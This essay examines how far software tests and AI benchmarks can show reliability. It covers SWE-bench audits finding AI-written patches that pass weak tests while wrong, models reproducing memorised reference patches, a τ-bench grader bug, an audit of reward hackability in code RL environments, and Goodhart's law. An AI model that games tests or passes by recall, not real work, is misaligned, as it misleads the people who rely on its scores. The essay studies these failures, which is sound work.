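Good testers choose inputs that are likely to expose a fault rather than sampling at random. Amrollahi and colleagues accept that this raises the effective value of e for the kinds of bug the testers have in mind. If each chosen test had a 10% chance of exposing a certain defect, 29 independent passes would leave less than a 5% chance of missing it. Random testing would need about 30,000 passes to do the same for the one-in-10,000 defect. One well-chosen test was enough to expose the defect in Java's binary search.

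How much a failed attempt to provoke a harmful answer lowers the odds that a model is unsafe depends on the gap between the success rates against unsafe and acceptable models. Kaur illustrates this with invented rates. If an expert's attempts succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones, one failed attempt cuts the odds that a model is unsafe ninefold. A fixed test set would need about 4,400 prompts, all passed, to cut the odds as much if each prompt had a 0.1% chance of provoking a harmful answer from an unsafe model and a 0.05% chance from an acceptable one. But if the expert succeeded against 85% of acceptable models instead of 10%, a failed attempt would cut the odds by only a third.

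However, chosen tests are not a sample of real use, so we cannot use the rule of three to put an upper limit on the failure rate from their results. They are also unlikely to catch a kind of fault that nobody thought of.

Testers can also measure how likely each query is to produce an unwanted behaviour, instead of recording only whether the test passed. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) describes doing this for a small set of queries, then extrapolating from the most dangerous ones to the much larger number that a model will receive in use. The forecast still depends on the small set being representative and on the extrapolation continuing to hold.

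Another reply is that most faults are not rare, so a modest suite will find them. Butler and Finelli's data support this for early debugging. One program failed on 98% of inputs at the first recorded stage but only 0.08% at the sixth. Faults that fail often are found and fixed first, so those that remain tend to be rarer. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running. Frequent faults therefore cause most of the failures that users see, but a program that has survived long testing may still contain many rare ones.

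The best argument for testing is that many systems do not need to be ultra-reliable. Butler and Finelli reserve that word for fewer than one failure in ten million hours, and call anything between that and one in a thousand hours moderate. The rule of three gives the amount of failure-free testing needed for various targets:

| Highest acceptable rate | Testing without failure, for 95% confidence |
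|---|---|
| 1 harmful answer in 100 prompts | 299 prompts |
| 1 failure in 10,000 demands | 30,000 demands |
| 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles | 3.9 million miles |
| 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles | 275 million miles |
| 1 failure in a billion hours | 3 billion hours |

Seven of the eight AI test suites that Kaur examined have enough prompts for the first target, but none has the roughly 3,000 needed for a rate of one in 1,000.

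The three driving rates are those of American drivers in 2013 and come from *Driving to Safety*, a study for the research organisation RAND by Kalra and Paddock. They calculated that 100 self-driving cars, running day and night at 25 miles an hour, would need about 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. Google's cars had driven about 1.3 million miles by 2015.

Its successor, Waymo, has since come close to that distance. Waymo reports that its driverless taxis had covered about 271 million miles in five American cities by June 2026. By its estimate, they had 95% fewer crashes causing serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, or roughly 3 instead of 58. This is good evidence about serious crashes as a group, but much weaker evidence about deaths alone, since the national rate would predict only about three deaths over that distance. Waymo gathered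 this evidence by carrying passengers, so the results could not have informed the decision to start carrying them. Koopman's objection about software updates also applies.

Testing can establish ultra-reliability for some systems. If an emergency system has to act only once a month and engineers can test it in a tenth of a second, they can run many years' worth of demands in a day. Butler and Finelli calculate that testing such a system to their one-in-a-billion target would take about 16 days instead of more than a million years. They add that this approach doesn't help with flight controls, which already process ten or more inputs a second.

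### The claims that survive

If a system passes n independent tests with no failures, and the oracle was sound, the tester can claim with 95% confidence that this version fails on fewer than about 3 in n inputs of the kind tested. A tester who chose inputs to expose certain suspected defects can claim that those defects are now unlikely. For most complex software, neither result can establish ultra-reliability before people start to use it.

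Stronger claims need evidence from outside the test results, such as a proof that covers all inputs or the track record of the people who built the system. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a track record is also weak evidence on its own. An assessor who starts with no opinion about a development method, and sees it succeed in ten projects out of ten, should put the chance of success in the eleventh at 11/12, or about 92%. Littlewood and Strigini recommend combining different kinds of evidence, but expect the gain to be modest.

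Engineers can also design systems so that no single program has to be so reliable. When Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 1993, guidelines for Britain's nuclear industry barred anyone from assuming that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so designers added separate safety mechanisms. In 2011 they argued that no single numerical limit applies to all software, because a protection system of a few lines of code and a national air traffic network allow very different kinds of evidence. They also found that requirements were becoming stricter faster than methods of checking them were improving. The protection system of the proposed EPR reactor in Britain was to fail no more than once in a billion demands, a target 100 times stricter than the one for Sizewell B, a British reactor from two decades earlier.

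## Whether the tests ask for what was wanted

The bound of 3/n limits how often a system gives results that the oracle would reject, but if the tests check for the wrong thing, a system can pass any number of them without doing what people wanted. Psychologists know this problem from intelligence tests, which nobody can check against a direct measurement of intelligence. They say a test has *construct validity* if it measures what people take it to measure. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) cites Cronbach and Meehl (1955), who wrote that the question of construct validity arises whenever people interpret a test as a measure of something they cannot measure directly.

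*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) applies the idea to *benchmarks*, sets of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems. A benchmark is valid to the degree that its score is evidence for a claim about the ability it is meant to measure. Among other things, its tasks must cover every important part of that ability and resemble real use. For example, a mathematics exam that bans calculators uses numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, so a high score does not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. Bean and 28 other reviewers read 445 articles introducing language model benchmarks, and only 53.4% of the articles offered any evidence of validity.

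A test's scores should also agree with those of other tests for the same thing. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares how 56 benchmarks rank AI models. The accuracy score of one of them, BBQ, is supposed to measure social bias, but its rankings are closer to those of the reasoning benchmarks than to those of the other bias benchmarks, so it may be measuring reasoning.

The same problem occurs in programming, even though anyone can run a program and see what it does. Several groups of researchers have measured how much it affects SWE-bench, a benchmark that grades AI systems by running the code they write.

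### How SWE-bench grades a patch

SWE-bench appeared in 2023 and has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an *issue*, which is a bug report or request that somebody filed with the project, and from the changes with which a developer later resolved it. A set of changes to a program is a *patch*, and the developer's own is the task's *reference patch*. Grading works as follows:

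1. The AI system receives the text of the issue and the project's code as it stood before the developer's fix. It does not see the tests.
2. The system edits the code, and the benchmark saves the edits as a patch.
3. The grader applies this patch to the old code and adds the tests that the developer wrote or changed for the original fix.
4. The grader runs those test files. Some of the tests failed before the developer's fix and passed after it, so they check whether the patch resolves the issue. Others passed both before and after, so they check whether the patch has broken anything.
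5. A small program called a parser reads the log and picks out the result of each test. The patch passes only if every listed test passes.

A system's score is the percentage of issues it resolves. Some of the original tasks were unfair or unclear, so OpenAI hired 93 developers to review 1,699 of them. In 2024 it released the best 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Most of the audits concern this version.

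The developers wrote their tests to check one known patch, but SWE-bench uses the same tests to judge any patch. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) requires the tests of a valid task to accept every solution that satisfies the instruction and reject all others. Tests that are too weak produce false passes, and tests that are too specific produce false fails.

### A password that is not text

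One of the tasks comes from Django, a framework for building websites. Django has a command that opens the site's PostgreSQL database using the password from the site's settings. The change requested in the issue was to put the password in an environment variable named `PGPASSWORD` and start the database program with Python's `subprocess.run`. That function accepts only text in environment variables, so the developer's patch converts the password to text with `str(passwd)` before storing it.

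In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) found 25 AI-written patches that leave out the conversion and store `passwd` as it is. The two versions behave the same if the password in the settings is text, such as `'secret'`. If it is a number, such as 12345 typed without quotation marks, the version without the conversion stops with an error. The project's tests tried only text passwords, and all 25 patches passed. One of them came from the system then ranked first on the benchmark's leaderboard.

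The tests executed the faulty line, but converting text to text changes nothing, so the fault never corrupted the program's data. A single test with a numeric password exposes it. Yu, Cao and colleagues count the 25 patches as wrong because `subprocess.run` needs text and the patches do not guarantee it. That judgement is open to some argument, since the issue, as they summarise it, does not mention numeric passwords, and one could argue that a password ought to be text anyway.

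### Wrong patches that passed

Researchers have studied how common false passes are by writing new tests and looking for cases where an AI system's patch behaves differently from the reference patch. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) used the language model GPT-4o to write the tests for SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Lite, a selection of 300 tasks. Whenever the patches gave different results, two of the researchers checked by hand whether the project's own tests were inadequate.

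They found 36 tasks with inadequate tests. In one, from the plotting library seaborn, a function had to handle missing values in two lists, x and y. The project's test used only data with values missing from both. One system's patch removed the missing values from each list separately and reported an error if the lists then had different lengths, as they do when only x has a missing value. On the 26 affected tasks in SWE-bench Verified, 92 of the 584 patches that had passed the original tests (15.7%) failed the new ones.

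Yu, Zhu and colleagues also found a defect in the grader. When a test's log entry ran over two lines, the parser could record a comment, such as "Regression for #9362", as the test's name and miss the real name. Correcting the parser changed the list of required tests for more than half of the tasks, and 79 patches in SWE-bench Verified that had counted as passes turned out to be wrong. Together, the new tests and the corrected parser exposed 345 false passes across the two versions of the benchmark. The leading system's score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 55.0% to 53.6%, tying it with the system that had ranked behind it.

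SWE-bench runs only the test files that the developer changed for the original fix. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) ran all of each project's tests on 877 passing patches from three AI systems, and 7.8% of the patches failed. One of these had changed how Django encodes user session data, which made the output incompatible with the existing function that decodes it. The test that fails because of this is in a file that SWE-bench never ran.

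Wang and colleagues then had a language model write tests to distinguish each patch from the reference patch, and 29.6% of the patches behaved differently. A difference is not necessarily an error, so they read 77 of these patches closely and judged 22 to be wrong and 4 to be right. One of the wrong patches was for the mathematics library SymPy, which in one mode was rejecting ordinary points as having imaginary coordinates. The patch switched off the check in that mode, so SymPy then accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates.

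The researchers could not decide whether the other 51 patches were correct, because the issue descriptions did not specify the behavior on which they differed from the developers' patches. In one task, a program had to save a figure and load it again. After loading, the developer's version gives access to the figure's canvas (the object that draws it) and the AI system's version does not, and nobody had written down whether it should. Extrapolating from the 22 clear errors, Wang and colleagues estimate that 11% of all passing patches are wrong, which inflates the systems' scores by about 6 percentage points.

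The largest of these audits is SWE-ABS, by Yu, Cao and colleagues. They collected 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 systems on SWE-bench Verified and strengthened the tests in two stages. First, a language model wrote tests for the issue, then added more to cover any relevant lines the first tests did not execute. Second, in a form of mutation testing, a model altered the reference patch to produce plausible but wrong patches that still passed, then wrote tests to reject them.

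The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of the 11,041 patches, or 19.8%, and caught at least one false pass in 251 of the 500 tasks. The leading system dropped to fifth place as its score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Adding tests for unexecuted lines raised the number of tasks with a detected false pass only from 190 to 198, and the mutation stage then raised it to 251. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, the most common faults were mistaken logic and fixes that handled the main case but missed others.

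These audits disagree on how many passing patches are wrong, as expected given that they use different extra tests. Yu, Cao and colleagues also ran the UTBoost tests on their 11,041 patches, and those tests rejected only 105, about 1%. The same patches look 99% or 80% correct depending on the extra tests. The count of wrong patches may be low only because the extra tests were weak, or high partly because it includes patches that differ from the reference in ways nobody had ruled out.

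Benchmarks with harder tasks can also have weak tests. SWE-Bench Pro, a later benchmark of the same kind, requires larger changes and covers several programming languages. Yu, Cao and colleagues strengthened the tests for 150 of its 731 public tasks and found false passes in 97 (65%), compared with 50% for SWE-bench Verified. They drew the 150 from tasks that at least one system had passed, so the share for the whole benchmark is probably lower.

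### What the maintainers would accept

A project's maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into it, may reject a patch that does everything described in the issue. In March 2026 METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study of how often this happens. It recruited four active maintainers from scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three of the 12 projects in SWE-bench Verified. They reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 issues, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. They said whether they would accept each patch or request changes, and gave their main reason. The patches came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025, and 265 of them had passed the benchmark's tests.

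The maintainers also reviewed 47 reference patches that the projects had accepted years before. They accepted only 68% of these. METR adjusted for this inconsistency by expressing each model's acceptance rate as a percentage of 68%, so a model with 34% of its patches accepted scores 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the models scored on average 24.2 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the tests. Without it, the gap was 34.9 points. METR concludes that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed.

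The maintainers rejected patches for three main reasons: the patch did not correctly resolve the issue, it resolved the issue but broke something else in the project, or its code was of poor quality, for instance long-winded or inconsistent with the project's conventions. The first two kinds of patch are false passes if the benchmark is supposed to measure whether a patch works. The third is a false pass only if people read the score as the share of a project's issues that an AI system could take over. The mix of reasons also varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than its predecessor, but the maintainers also found that more of its passing patches did not work. With Claude 4 Opus, more of the complaints were about quality alone.

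METR does not treat the gap as a fundamental limit on what the models can do. The models had one attempt at each issue, whereas a human developer normally gets comments and revises the patch, and METR thinks better instructions could probably remove many of the objections. The reviews were also somewhat artificial, because the maintainers could not run their usual automatic checks, the issues were old, and a reviewer might have recognised a reference patch. The study covers one benchmark and one way of running the models, and its newest model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, is now several generations old. METR also found that the scores from maintainers were rising more slowly than those from the tests, but it calls the evidence weak, and the difference largely disappeared when it left out GPT-5.

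### Correct patches that failed

The errors so far all make AI systems look better than they are, but OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes errors that make them look worse. By February 2026 the best scores had reached 80.9% and were rising slowly. To find out whether the models or the tasks were at fault for the remaining failures, OpenAI had at least six experienced engineers review each of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these tasks.

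The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that requires a detail of the developer's own solution. In a task from pylint, a tool that checks Python code, the developer wrote a new function called `get_annotation`, and the tests import it by that name, which the issue does not mention. A patch that solves the problem without a function of that name fails at the import, before any test runs.

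Another 18.8% of the audited tasks had tests for behavior that the issue did not mention. In one, a SymPy developer had addressed three issues with the function `nthroot_mod` in a single patch. The benchmark gives the AI system the text of only one issue, but the tests cover all three. Models often fixed the issue they were given but failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% rate does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose to audit tasks that a strong model had trouble with. The audit found 82 flawed tasks, about 16% of the 500, and the unaudited tasks may include more. METR had also looked for false fails, by showing its maintainers 31 patches, covering 27 issues, that had failed the tests. The maintainers found that the tests had rejected a valid patch in only one of those issues. The two results are compatible, because METR's sample is so small that a true rate of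 19% would still fall within the 95% interval, and because a test that could reject a correct patch does not always do so.

The flawed tasks also make a pass harder to interpret, because a model can pass by remembering the answer. SWE-bench is made of public code, which AI companies use for training, and OpenAI found that every leading model it examined could reproduce the reference patch or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. Its own GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue does not explicitly ask for, and the model's written reasoning shows that it remembered the parameter from Django's release notes. A model that works only from the issue will probably fail a task like that. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-Bench Pro.

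OpenAI withdrew the recommendation later in 2026. Its report *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of all 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. The best score on the benchmark had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious, and AI agents investigated these by reading the code and running the tests. A researcher made the final decisions, judging 200 tasks to be broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 to be broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

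Most of these flaws again lead to false fails. The tests enforce unstated details, or the prompt leaves out what the tests require or points the model towards the wrong behaviour. Tests that check too little of the requested feature, and so let incomplete work pass, were the main problem in only 4.1% of the benchmark's tasks according to the agents, and 9.4% according to the engineers. SWE-ABS caught false passes in 65% of its sample from the same benchmark, but the figures aren't directly comparable. SWE-ABS counts a task if a new test rejects even one passing patch, whereas OpenAI's reviewers judged whether the task was broken. OpenAI's filter also relied partly on records of failed attempts, which are more useful for finding tests that are too strict than tests that are too weak.

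Dan and colleagues at Scale AI and Reflection AI went through the same 731 tasks to repair them. Over 404 hours, 23 engineers judged every problem that AI agents had reported, and a final review covered the whole set. The team repaired 391 tasks and discarded 89, leaving 642.

| Main defect | Repaired | Discarded | Typical effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instruction does not state | 119 | 22 | False fail |
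| Instruction contradicts the tests | 10 | 5 | False fail |
| Fault in the grading software or its set-up | 228 | 19 | False fail |
| Instruction gives away the solution | 18 | 4 | Task too easy |
| Tests check too little | 1 | 33 | False pass |
| Other | 15 | 6 | Varies |

The third row needs some caution because nobody counted how many correct patches the old grading files had rejected. Most of the row's repairs removed a risk of false fails by adjusting those files, for example to run only the relevant tests instead of the project's entire suite, which had sometimes run out of time or memory. Without that row, defects that cause false fails still affect more tasks than weak tests do (156 versus 34).

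Claude Opus 5 resolved 99.4% of the tasks on the repaired benchmark. The best score OpenAI had reported on the original was 80.3%, though newer models must account for part of the difference.

### Whether stronger tests solve the problem

Adding tests can strengthen a weak suite, but the new tests can be defective too. Language models can now write them cheaply: SWE-ABS spent about $5 for each task in which it caught a false pass. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 write tests for 11 tasks from SWE-bench Verified to reject wrong patches that the existing tests accepted. Rajan then ran each new test on the reference patch, which any fair test should accept. Of 111 tests, 105 gave a clear result, and 65 of those (61.9%) rejected the reference patch.

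Rajan examined six such tests from another run and found an ordinary programming error in each. One imported a module from the wrong place, and another checked for the opposite of what the function's documentation describes. The sample is small and the model dates from 2025, so 61.9% is not a general error rate for AI-written tests, but it does show that someone needs to check the tests themselves.

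Asking another AI model to review the new tests worked badly. In four runs, Rajan had a model judge whether each test would reject the wrong patch it was written for. Running the tests could settle 61 of the judge's yes answers, and 31 of those were right. In 14 of the other cases the test rejected the reference patch, and in 16 it accepted both patches. In the run where nobody had first checked the tests against the reference patch, the judge reported that 7 of 8 tasks were repaired, but running the tests confirmed only one.

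Running every new test on both the correct and the wrong patch takes little effort and would catch all these errors, but not the flaws that OpenAI found. The reference patch passes the pylint test that imports `get_annotation`, because the same developer wrote both, and many wrong patches fail it. The test's fault appears only when someone submits a different correct solution.

Yu, Cao and colleagues tried to supply such solutions. They had models write variants of the reference patch, and loosened any test that rejected a variant the models judged equivalent. They then inspected all 500 tasks by hand and found 53 whose added tests still depended on details of the reference patch. They corrected these tests before calculating the results given above. Leaving out those 53 tasks instead would have reduced the number of rejected patches from 2,184 to 1,683.

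Dan and colleagues used people instead. After an engineer rewrote an instruction, a second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference patch, wrote a solution from the new text. The team kept the rewritten instruction only if this solution passed the hidden tests. This directly checks for false fails, though a single solution can reveal only some of them. The team hardly tried to strengthen weak tests, adding one check to one test and discarding the other 33 tasks in that group.

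Repairs of this kind also change what the benchmark measures. Most of the 119 instructions that Dan and colleagues completed gained a detail that the tests already enforced, such as an exact value or the order of a list. This makes the grading fairer, but few bug reports are so precise. A programmer who receives a vague report has to study the surrounding code or ask what its writer meant, and a high score on fully specified tasks is weaker evidence of the ability to do this. A stronger test also can't settle the 51 patches that Wang and colleagues were unable to judge, because somebody would first have to decide what the program should do.

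Even good tests can give wrong results if the software that applies them is faulty. *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) describes such a fault in the grader for τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent deals with a simulated customer and changes records in a shop's database. The grader decides whether the agent succeeded by comparing the final database with the one that a reference list of actions would produce. To create the reference version, it resets the database and carries out the reference actions in it, but it never restores the agent's version.

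The reset does not affect the benchmark's own score, because the grader takes a fingerprint of the agent's database beforehand. But Chen's software scored each conversation again after it had ended. By then the database held the reference solution, so the software was comparing that solution with itself. An agent could therefore pass the database check without changing anything.

Chen replayed each agent's actions from 4,320 recorded conversations on a clean database. The success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%, as 1,244 passes became fails and no fail became a pass. The ranking of the four agents also changed. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash dropped from first place, with 98.0%, to third, with 64.4%. Qwen3.7-Plus moved into first with 73.1%, but its lead over the next agent was too small for Chen to name a winner.

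A few simple tests of the oracle would have exposed the fault. Chen recommends checking that the grader fails an agent that does nothing, that it passes the reference solution, and that scoring leaves the database unchanged. Dan and colleagues ran the first two checks on their repaired benchmark and found that an empty patch fails every task and the reference patch passes every task.

To test such checks, Chen planted defects in the grader, as mutation testing does with ordinary programs. A set of eight checks detected 54 of the 57 faulty versions that behaved differently from the original. Chen designed both the checks and the defects, so the result does not show how well the checks would detect unfamiliar faults. The checks missed a defect that was already in the benchmark. τ-bench looks for required numbers in the agent's reply and accepts them inside longer numbers, so a reply of 1200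 would pass a test for 120. None of the eight checks included an answer that was nearly right.

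## What changes when passing becomes the target

The bound of 3/n applies only if nobody chose or changed the program because of its test results. But developers routinely edit a program until its suite passes, buyers pick the AI model with the best benchmark score, and AI companies train models by rewarding answers that pass. A pass then tends to stop being good evidence that the program works.

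The economist Charles Goodhart described the effect in 1975, in a paper on British monetary policy. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes his claim that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". For example, a central bank might notice that prices rise and fall with the amount of money in circulation, and try to control prices by limiting that amount. Banks and traders then find other ways to pay and lend, and the relationship breaks down.

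The psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar claim about social statistics, arguably before Goodhart. He wrote that the more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". People often attribute the popular wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good ...", to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, credit Keith Hoskin with the rewording and Strathern only with spreading it.

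Goodhart's statement implies that a test suite's pass rate will stop predicting how well a program works. Campbell's adds that the programs may also get worse, because their makers spend time on the tests instead of on the work. The popular version is the most sweeping, since Goodhart wrote only of a tendency. *Goodhart's law* now usually means that a proxy tends to stop tracking its goal once people or machines optimize for it.

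### Selecting from 10,000 programs

A pass can lose most of its value as evidence of correctness even if the tests don't change. Suppose a tool generates 10,000 candidate programs for a task and 100 are correct. All 100 pass the suite, but so do 2% of the 9,900 wrong ones, or 198 programs. About 34% of the 298 programs that pass are correct.

Now suppose the tool changes each program that fails and tests it again, until half of the wrong programs pass. There are now 4,950 false passes, so only 100 of the 5,050 passing programs, about 2%, are correct. The pass rate has risen from 3% to 51%, but the number of correct programs has not changed.

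In terms of Bayes' theorem, a pass used to multiply the odds that a program was correct by 50, and now it only doubles them. How much this matters depends on where the programs come from:

| Share of candidates that are correct | Share of passers that are correct, if 2% of wrong programs pass | The same, if 50% of wrong programs pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 34% | 2% |
| 50% | 98% | 67% |
| 90% | 99.8% | 95% |

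When a careful programmer who is usually right writes code to pass the tests, a pass is therefore still good evidence that the code is correct, but it is much weaker evidence when the code comes from a tool that produces mostly wrong programs.

The example assumes that the search never turns a wrong program into a correct one. Real debugging often does, which is why developers run tests. To keep 34% of the passing programs correct, the tool would have to repair about 1,900 of the 9,900 wrong programs if half of the rest still passed.

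### Four mechanisms

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four ways optimization can break the link between a measure and a goal. In their basic model, a *regulator* wants to achieve the goal but can observe only the measure, and keeps the options that score above some threshold.

*Regressional Goodhart* happens whenever the measure contains noise. If a team keeps the best-scoring of 50 patches, the winner is probably good, but it was probably also lucky in the choice of tests, so it will tend to score lower on new ones. Only an exact measure avoids this entirely.

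In *extremal Goodhart*, selection pushes the measure into a range where its usual relation to the goal no longer holds. Suppose that 3 of the 100 tests in a suite have wrong expected values. A perfect program passes 97 tests, and below that point a higher score usually means a better program. To score 98 or more, a program must reproduce at least one of the suite's mistakes, so requiring a score of 100 would reject every correct program. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was built for. The same problem can arise when someone fits a simple rule to ordinary cases and then uses it to choose extreme ones.

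With *causal Goodhart*, the regulator's own action breaks the link between the measure and the goal. Projects with many tests may have few bugs because careful teams write more tests and also make fewer mistakes. If a manager notices this pattern and orders every team to double its tests, the number of tests will rise, but the teams will be no more careful. A cruder case is a manager who deletes the failing tests. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that a causal failure can occur even when the regulator knows exactly how things stand, because intervening can change them.

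*Adversarial Goodhart* involves somebody else with different aims. A company that pays a contractor for each passing test gives the contractor a reason to look up stored answers. In the standard example, the cobra effect, the British authorities in colonial India supposedly offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. The same problem can arise without payment if buyers choose AI models by a public benchmark, because a developer can train a model on that benchmark's problems before the buyers look.

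In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2024) find it misleading to call only one of the four cases causal. They group the regressional and extremal cases as errors of inference, in which someone reads too much into a high score but the world stays the same. In the causal and adversarial cases, the attempt to raise the score changes the world, and the two differ only in who makes the change. With a test suite, a team that only chooses among finished programs can be misled by luck and by faults in the suite, while a team that rewards programmers for passing tests also changes what they write.

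### The CAST trial

A medical trial shows how much harm acting on a proxy can do even when nobody is cheating. In the 1980s, doctors knew that heart attack survivors with frequent irregular heartbeats were more likely to die suddenly. Many prescribed drugs that suppress such beats, expecting to prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether the drugs did so.

The researchers first tried the drugs on each patient. For the main comparison, they took only the patients whose irregular beats the drugs had suppressed and randomly assigned them to a drug or a placebo. *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (Echt et al., 1991) reports the results for two of the drugs. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on one of these drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5%).

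Before the comparison began, the treatment had worked in every one of these patients by the usual measure, the count of irregular beats. That count predicted death in untreated people, probably in large part because a badly damaged heart causes both irregular beats and death. The drugs suppressed the beats without repairing the heart, and they could also set off dangerous rhythms of their own. No amount of further data on irregular beats would have revealed this. The researchers found out because they counted deaths and compared them with deaths in a placebo group.

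### Measure, goal and error

The size of the loss from optimizing a proxy depends on how the proxy goes wrong. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, study it with the equation

measure = goal + error

A program's test score is the measure, its true quality is the goal, and everything else that affects the score is the error. El-Mhamdi and Hoang initially assume that the error is independent of the goal, so good and bad programs are equally likely to get lucky scores.

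Suppose that both parts follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Quality averages 50 points with a standard deviation of 10, and the error averages 0 with a standard deviation of 5. The variances, which are the squares of these deviations, are 100 and 25, and the variance of the score is their sum, 125. The expected quality of a program with a given score is then

50 + (100 / 125) × (score − 50)

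On average, a fifth of a program's lead over the others is error. The best-scoring of 100 programs will typically score about 78 and have a quality of about 72. The best-scoring of 10,000 will score about 93 and have a quality of about 84. The gap between score and quality grows from about 6 points to 9, but the program chosen from the larger group is still 12 points better.

The score becomes less useful for comparing the top programs. Its correlation with quality is 0.89 among all the programs, about 0.53 among the top 1%, and about 0.42 among the top 0.01%. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that this correlation approaches zero as selection gets stricter, but extremely slowly. Majka and El-Mhamdi call the situation *benign* because quality keeps rising, so the score is still worth optimizing in this case despite the weaker correlation.

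### Rare, very large errors

A distribution has a *heavy tail* if very large values, though rare, are far more common than in a bell curve. An error of 50 points is practically impossible in the example above, but a fault in a grading program can add any number of points to a score.

Suppose that the quality of 10,000 programs is spread evenly between 0 and 100. Each program's score equals its quality, except that a fault in the grader adds 1,000 points to 10 programs at random. Somebody who keeps only the top scorers gets these results:

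| Programs kept | Average quality |
|---|---|
| All 10,000 | 50 |
| Top 1,000 | 95 |
| Top 300 | 97 |
| Top 50 | 90 |
| Top 10 | 50 |

Selection helps until the ten lucky programs make up a noticeable share of those kept. After that, every further cut removes good programs and keeps the lucky ones.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang find the same rise and fall with a smoother kind of heavy tail, in which the probability of an error of size x is proportional to 1/x<sup>β</sup>. They let the goal G vary evenly between 0 and 1, and set a high threshold m for the measure. To get past the threshold, a program needs an error of at least m − G, so a worse program needs a bigger error. With this kind of tail, errors that exceed a high bar exceed it by an amount proportional to the bar itself. The expected score of a program that gets through is therefore

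m + (m − G) / (β − 2)

which is higher for worse programs. If m is 10 and β is 3.5, the worst programs that pass score 16.7 on average and the best score 16.0. Raising the threshold then removes more of the good programs than the bad ones.

Selection has different effects with other error distributions because the errors exceed the bar by different amounts. If errors are exponentially distributed, the expected excess is the same however high the bar is, so beyond a certain point further selection neither raises nor lowers quality. The tail of the quality distribution matters too. If programs of extraordinary quality are more common than extraordinary errors, a very high score most likely comes from a very good program, and selection works extremely well.

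For their heavy-tailed cases, El-Mhamdi and Hoang offer a rough guide to when selection may begin to do harm. A correlation of 0.9 between measure and goal may not justify keeping fewer than about half of the candidates, and selecting the top 1% safely would require a correlation of about 0.99995. The guide is not a general law, since selecting the top 3% in the table above still works well with a correlation of only about 0.67. But it shows that a high correlation over all candidates is weak evidence that the measure tracks the goal among the top few.

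The damage an independent error can do is also limited. A better program is always at least as likely to pass a threshold as a worse one, so the programs that pass cannot be worse on average than programs chosen at random. In the table, the top 10 and the whole group are equally good on average.

### When the error depends on the goal

In testing, the error in a program's score, meaning the gap between the score and the program's true quality, often depends on that quality. A program that looks up stored answers can score well without doing any of the work, so its error is very large, and the worst programs may have the highest scores. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that if large errors are most likely where the goal is very low, optimizing the measure can make the goal worse without limit. This can happen even when the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the goal.

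El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulate a simple recommendation system. It suggests content, asks the user whether they want more or less of something, and adjusts its next suggestion by a certain step. Users gradually come to prefer what they have been shown, and the measure of their satisfaction underestimates how fast this happens. Across 100,000 step sizes, the correlation between the measure and users' true satisfaction was 0.8. The step size that scored highest on the measure gave a true satisfaction of 986, while the best one gave 56,539. The researchers do not regard such a simple model as compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows that the option with the highest score can be a very poor one even when the measure correlates well with the true goal overall.

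Majka and El-Mhamdi work out what dependence does when goal and error are both normally distributed. Let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error, and c their covariance, which is positive if better programs tend to have larger errors and negative if worse programs do. For high scores, each extra point of score then brings an expected gain in quality of

(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

| a | b | c | Quality gained per extra point of score |
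|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 25 | 0 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 25 | 25 | 0.71 |
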